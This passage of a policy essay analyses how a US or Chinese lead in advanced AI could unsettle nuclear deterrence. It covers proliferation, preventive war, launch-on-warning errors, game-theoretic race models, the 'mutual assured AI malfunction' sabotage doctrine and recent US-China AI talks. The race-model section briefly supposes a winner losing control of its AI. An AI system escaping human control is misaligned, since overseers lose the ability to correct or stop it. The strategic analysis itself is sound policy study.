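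American allies would probably be safer if the United States led in AI, since it could defend them without threatening nuclear war. If China led, American conventional forces could do less to help these allies, so they would depend much more on America's promise to defend them with nuclear weapons.

### Would more countries build the bomb?

One country's lead in AI would give vulnerable countries a strong reason to want nuclear weapons. If conventional defence no longer worked and an ally's promise to protect them looked doubtful, a small arsenal might seem the only protection left. Bracken thinks nuclear weapons are already more deeply embedded in international politics than they were in the Cold War, including among second- and third-tier powers.

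AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to build. Fearon thinks it might begin to spread access to them, or at least to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Even with the knowledge to build a bomb, a country still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised equipment that is hard to hide.

The leader would have good reasons to stop new nuclear powers from emerging, and better tools for finding secret weapons programmes. If a programme took two years and the leader had a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, the chance of discovery before it finished would be about 71 per cent. If AI doubled the monthly chance to 10 per cent, the total would rise to about 92 per cent. On discovering a programme, the leader might respond with sanctions, sabotage or an attack.

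A country that succeeded would at first have only a few warheads and perhaps nowhere safe to keep them. Like the small Soviet force of the 1950s, these warheads might deter an attack in peacetime but invite one if war broke out.

Rich countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and South Korea, would have the best chance of building an arsenal quickly. Both are American allies, so if the United States were the AI leader, they would need their own weapons less, and Washington could press them not to build any, as it pressed South Korea and Taiwan during the Cold War. If China were the leader, they would want the weapons more and the United States might object less, but China would have strong reasons to stop them before they finished.

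## What would states do if they feared losing their deterrent?

Countries without nuclear weapons might respond to a rival's AI lead by building some. A country that has them might fear that the lead will soon make its weapons useless, and might take dangerous steps to prevent that, even if the fear is unjustified. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. For example, if Chinese leaders thought an American AI could find all their submarines, they would act on that belief even if it couldn't find any.

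A government that feared losing its deterrent would have trouble checking whether the fear was justified. The state leading in AI has good reason to hide its best methods, while AI companies attract investors by describing how powerful their products will be. Mueller advises the American government not to oversell what AGI could do for its military, but he admits that the government's statements carry little weight compared with the companies'.

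Mueller points out that fear leads to war only if a government also decides that attacking is better than not attacking, and governments usually decide that it isn't. States have had plenty of reasons to fight each other over the past 80 years but have rarely done so.

### Why a promise might not be enough

A state with a growing AI lead could try to calm its rivals by promising never to exploit its future strength. Even if the promise were sincere, nothing would force the state to keep it once it was strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon gave the best-known account of it in a 1995 article. The problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

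Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and the other 90 over all later years. A war would give the winner everything and do 5 worth of damage to each side. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to each. An even split would give each 50, so both should prefer that to war.

But suppose that by next year the AI leader will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. Its rival could then get only 0.1 × 90 − 5 = 4 by fighting, so the leader would have no reason to let it keep more than about 4 of the remaining 90. Even if the leader gave up all of this year's 10, the rival could count on only 14 in total. The rival would do better to fight now, although both sides would prefer an even split that lasted.

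Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If a war now would do 60 in damage to each side instead of 5, fighting would be worth −10 to the rival, so it would accept even a very bad peace. A state that feared losing its deterrent would therefore be unlikely to start an all-out war while both sides could still destroy each other. It would have more reason to try a limited attack on the leader's AI project, hoping that the leader wouldn't risk nuclear war over some data centres.

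Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would invite this kind of attack. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps even a few small nuclear weapons, but it would have to act before the leader finished its AI, because afterwards it might be too late. A state could avoid being attacked if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have little reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race, which would mean the race was dangerously close.

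Stealing the leader's AI would be safer for the lagging state than attacking it. Better security against spies would protect the leader's advantage, but it could leave its rival with no peaceful way to catch up. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the lagging states regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

War games are weak evidence about what real governments would do, and China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts don't currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. But desperate governments have started disastrous wars, and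 Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941.

A leading state that had just developed AGI might also sabotage its rivals' projects before they caught up. A lagging state that expected this would have another reason to act early.

### More warheads and faster launches

A frightened government could also change its nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that better missile defences or targeting could drive an arms race and lead states to control their weapons in more dangerous ways, though he doesn't expect AI to end nuclear deterrence. Some changes, such as netting or quieter submarines, add little risk, but others make an accidental war more likely.

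The simplest response is to build more warheads. If a government wants 20 to survive, and expects a first strike to destroy 90 per cent of its arsenal, it needs 200. If progress in AI makes it expect to lose 99 per cent, it needs 2,000. Having more weapons to guard, move and maintain creates more chances for something to go wrong. A larger arsenal can also threaten more of the silos of the state leading in AI, which may respond by putting its missiles on higher alert. But building warheads takes years, which gives both governments time to reconsider.

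Launching on warning is much quicker to adopt, because the missiles are already in place, but the warning may be false. In November 1979, American computers showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An officer who believed that AI had made small, precise attacks possible couldn't rely on that reasoning.

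Fear can also change how a leader interprets an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm that passes every check is one in 1,000. A convincing alarm is then ten times as likely to be false as real, and a sensible leader would wait. Now suppose the leader comes to believe, from reports about a rival's AI, that the chance of an attack is one in 100. The same alarm would seem ten times as likely to be real as false. If the reports were wrong, a leader who launched in response would probably be starting a nuclear war by mistake.

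A government that feared losing contact with its forces could let commanders fire without an order from its leaders. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, for use if an attack left them no time or means to reach him. Delegating this authority makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but it also lets more people start a war. If 20 commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2 per cent. Delegation would be a drastic change for China, which has always kept tight political control over its warheads.

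Finally, a state could attack the satellites tracking its missile trucks. The leader might not know whether its rival was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them, particularly if the attack also damaged satellites that give warning of a launch. In 2018, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems. A nuclear explosion in orbit would be even more indiscriminate. An American nuclear test at an altitude of 400 km in 1962 damaged several satellites, and thousands more are in orbit today.

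Mueller is less worried about accidental war because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the evidence comes from conventional wars, which governments usually had days or weeks to think about. It is less relevant to a leader who has ten minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

These measures could also make each other more dangerous. A government that had just lost some of its satellites would be more likely to believe a report of incoming missiles, and if it had delegated authority to launch, more people could act on that report.

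### Three models of the race

Fear of falling behind may also make states race harder. Several researchers have used game theory to study whether two rivals such as the United States and China would race to build advanced AI or hold back. They reach different conclusions, partly because they assume different outcomes for the loser.

Katzke and Futerman model two states that each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect the paper's argument that even the winner would face a serious risk of war, of losing control of its AI, and of the AI's controllers seizing power at home.

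With these payoffs, a state does best by holding back if its rival does too, and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is therefore better if q is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little over 11 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back.

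That encouraging result depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. If it were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thought its own AI was safe and its own institutions were strong might well value racing alone at closer to 12.

Tan is more pessimistic. In this model, two identical states decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it turns out to be safe, D the damage to each state if it doesn't, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The payoffs are

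Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected damage, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so a worse catastrophe gives it no extra reason to let its rival go first.

Suppose V is 10, π is 0.9, D is 100 and I is 1, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The leader can expect to lose 2 and the follower 10, so both states would try to be first, even though neither would lose anything if both held back. If D rose to 1,000, the leader would expect to lose 92 and the follower 100, so leading would still be better by 8. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases where states race even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this region grows as D rises.

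Tan's conclusion relies on two strong assumptions: a state's rival will deploy AGI even if the state waits, and the winner will dominate the loser completely. Tan defends the first by saying that the model describes a race already under way. On the second, Tan states that the loser has no credible second strike, and contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits stays safe and a larger D discourages attack.

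But whether AGI would defeat the second strike is disputed. If the loser kept its nuclear deterrent, it would probably also keep its territory, its government and some access to the new technology, so S would be well above zero. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears once S reaches about 44 per cent. A deterrent alone might not preserve that much, since a state could be safe from invasion and still lose most of the economic benefits. Still, Tan's model can't show that nuclear-armed states are bound to race, because it assumes that their nuclear weapons won't protect them.

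The model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, is better suited to this question because the loser always gets something. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. One of them gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one in two. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

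(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If it is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they can hold back together, but each still needs to trust the other. With these payoffs, the confidence a country needs is the left-hand side divided by c. The table shows the result for different values of B when A is 100 and x is 0.25.

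| What the loser gets (B) | Confidence needed if c is 30 | Confidence needed if c is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | No amount is enough |
| 40 | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 70 | 25% | 75% |
| 90 | 8% | 25% |

Nuclear weapons don't appear in the model, but a secure second strike raises B by limiting what the winner can do to the loser, and so makes restraint easier. If a government came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it would lose its deterrent if it lost the race, its estimate of B would fall, and it might start racing when it would otherwise have held back.

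Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round and AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI is probably still many rounds away and slow, careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later rounds to carry it out in.

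In all these models, trust depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm the race while both states were far from AGI, but could cause a final sprint once one learned that its rival was close. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can easily spot. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful, because military and civilian AI look nearly identical and inspectors would therefore need access to software and data that reveal military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's argument seems stronger, since satellites can show that a rival has built a large data centre but not what it is training there.

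None of the three models lets one state sabotage the other's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds this option and finds that, in a game played once, both sides sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could still make cooperation possible.

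### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In their 2025 strategy, they argue that if a rival tries to build an AI that could dominate a great power, the great power will disable the project first. If every state knows this, no state should have a reason to seek a monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

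A state could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model's training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or, as IAPS describes, physical strikes on the computers and power supplies that AI projects depend on.

Both kinds of deterrence rely on each side being vulnerable, but they work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
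|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A large nuclear attack is unmistakable once it lands | Much of the progress is in software that outsiders can't see |
| Red line | Nuclear attack or conquest | A level of AI progress that nobody has defined |
| Timing | The victim can respond afterwards | The rival must act before the AI is finished |
| Retaliation | Punishes the attacker with far more harm than it could hope to gain | Stops or delays the project, and the target may then strike back |

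The most important difference between sabotage and a secure second strike is timing. A state with a secure second strike can wait, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes building a superintelligence, because the rival may be able to protect the finished system. If the state is unsure how close its rival is, attacking now will always seem safer than waiting.

Threatening to retaliate in kind might not stop a saboteur either. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker data centres to destroy the leader's best ones, since it could still gain from the exchange. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than equal damage, and such a threat might not be believable.

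Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in a 2025 RAND commentary, which Mazarr summarises. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. In their view, MAIM wouldn't deter a state that thought it could reach superintelligence before being hit. They fear the two sides would watch each other with growing paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

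Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics, but "Superintelligence Strategy" already answers some of these objections. It doesn't expect states to begin by bombing hundreds of targets, since hacking or a well-placed saboteur might be enough. The main threshold it identifies is the point at which AI does AI research by itself. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. Finally, it argues that MAIM already describes the position the great powers are in. If that is right, governments can make the threat of sabotage safer but can't choose whether it exists.

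The reply about hacking answers the claim that sabotage is impossible well, but it makes the deterrent look weaker. If the American lead is four to eight months and each successful cyberattack sets American developers back two months, China would need two to four successful attacks just to draw level, and American companies would be fixing their weaknesses after each one. The proposed red line doesn't help much either, because AI already does a good deal of AI research, and the share that people still do will probably shrink gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to attack.

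The claim that states might turn to sabotage anyway is much stronger. A government that believed it was about to lose its deterrent would consider almost anything short of nuclear war, whether or not it had adopted a doctrine like MAIM. Its nuclear weapons would also protect it if it chose sabotage, because the victim couldn't respond by invading. MAIM therefore partly depends on the nuclear deterrence that superintelligence is supposed to threaten.

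### Resilience, restraint or openness

Mueller describes three ways a state can discourage an attack on an AI project: make the attack less likely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or give the rival less reason to want it. These can conflict. For example, spreading data centres out and guarding them better makes an attack harder, but it may also make a rival less confident that it could destroy them if necessary, which it might have found reassuring.

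Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, emphasise making an attack less likely to succeed. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would be dangerous for the United States. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition however it went, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive being second has less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead. They based the strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

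Mazarr's proposal is similar but puts more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr accepts that the promises would achieve little by themselves, because the two governments don't trust each other, but he sees them as a starting point for other measures.

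Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If AI becomes superhuman at programming years before it is very useful in biology or military planning, there may never be a moment when one country can impose its will on the rest. He is probably right about weapons that have to be built, but his strategy would be much harder to sustain if a military advantage came suddenly from software.

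Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how much their rivals can do. States tend to assume the worst when they are uncertain, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the early nuclear age. Her view is almost the opposite of that of people who want to slow down, because she thinks faster progress would shorten this period. She also thinks more openness would make it less frightening. Governments would be able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of what a system could do, but companies would not have to publish everything.

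Kreps also hopes AGI could help prevent crises. It might warn a president that a blockade would look like the start of an invasion, or estimate how a rival would respond to sanctions. If several governments used similar methods to simulate a crisis, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen next.

Shortening the wait for AGI could remove decades of uncertainty if AGI is still 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps assumes. But Miles Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then looks closer to his timetable than to hers, even if he turns out to be a few years early, so the wait may already be short. Brundage also thinks that racing makes companies cut corners on safety.

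The other problem is that a state would still keep its most threatening abilities secret. China could know how well an American model did on every public test and still not know whether the US Navy had used it to find Chinese submarines. Openness about AI in general might reduce the fear of a surprise breakthrough, but it would do much less to reassure a government worried about its deterrent.

A leading state could ease its rivals' fear of losing their deterrent by limiting the weapons that could stop them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, when each agreed to build almost no defences against long-range missiles. Large radars and interceptor sites were easy to see, so each side could check that the other was complying. But a state can leave such a treaty, as the United States did in 2002 after giving six months' notice.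 A similar agreement could cover interceptors in orbit, but it could not easily cover software that finds submarines or breaks into command networks.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. It was a political statement with no treaty behind it and no way to verify compliance.

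The statement also covers very little. Neither government was known to be planning to let a computer order a nuclear attack, so neither had to give anything up. The statement doesn't rule out launching on warning, or using AI to search for the other country's missiles, detect an attack, or recommend a response. Under its terms, a leader with three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still be in control.

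Talks resumed in the autumn of 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but didn't explain what these would be. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

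The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be much broader than the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear use. But Voice of America (2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, it isn't clear which decisions would be covered or what a person would have to do to be "involved".

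For now, the incident channel may be the most useful result. If a Chinese command network failed during a crisis, officials in Beijing could use the channel to ask whether the United States was responsible. They might not believe the answer, but asking would give them an alternative to preparing to launch.
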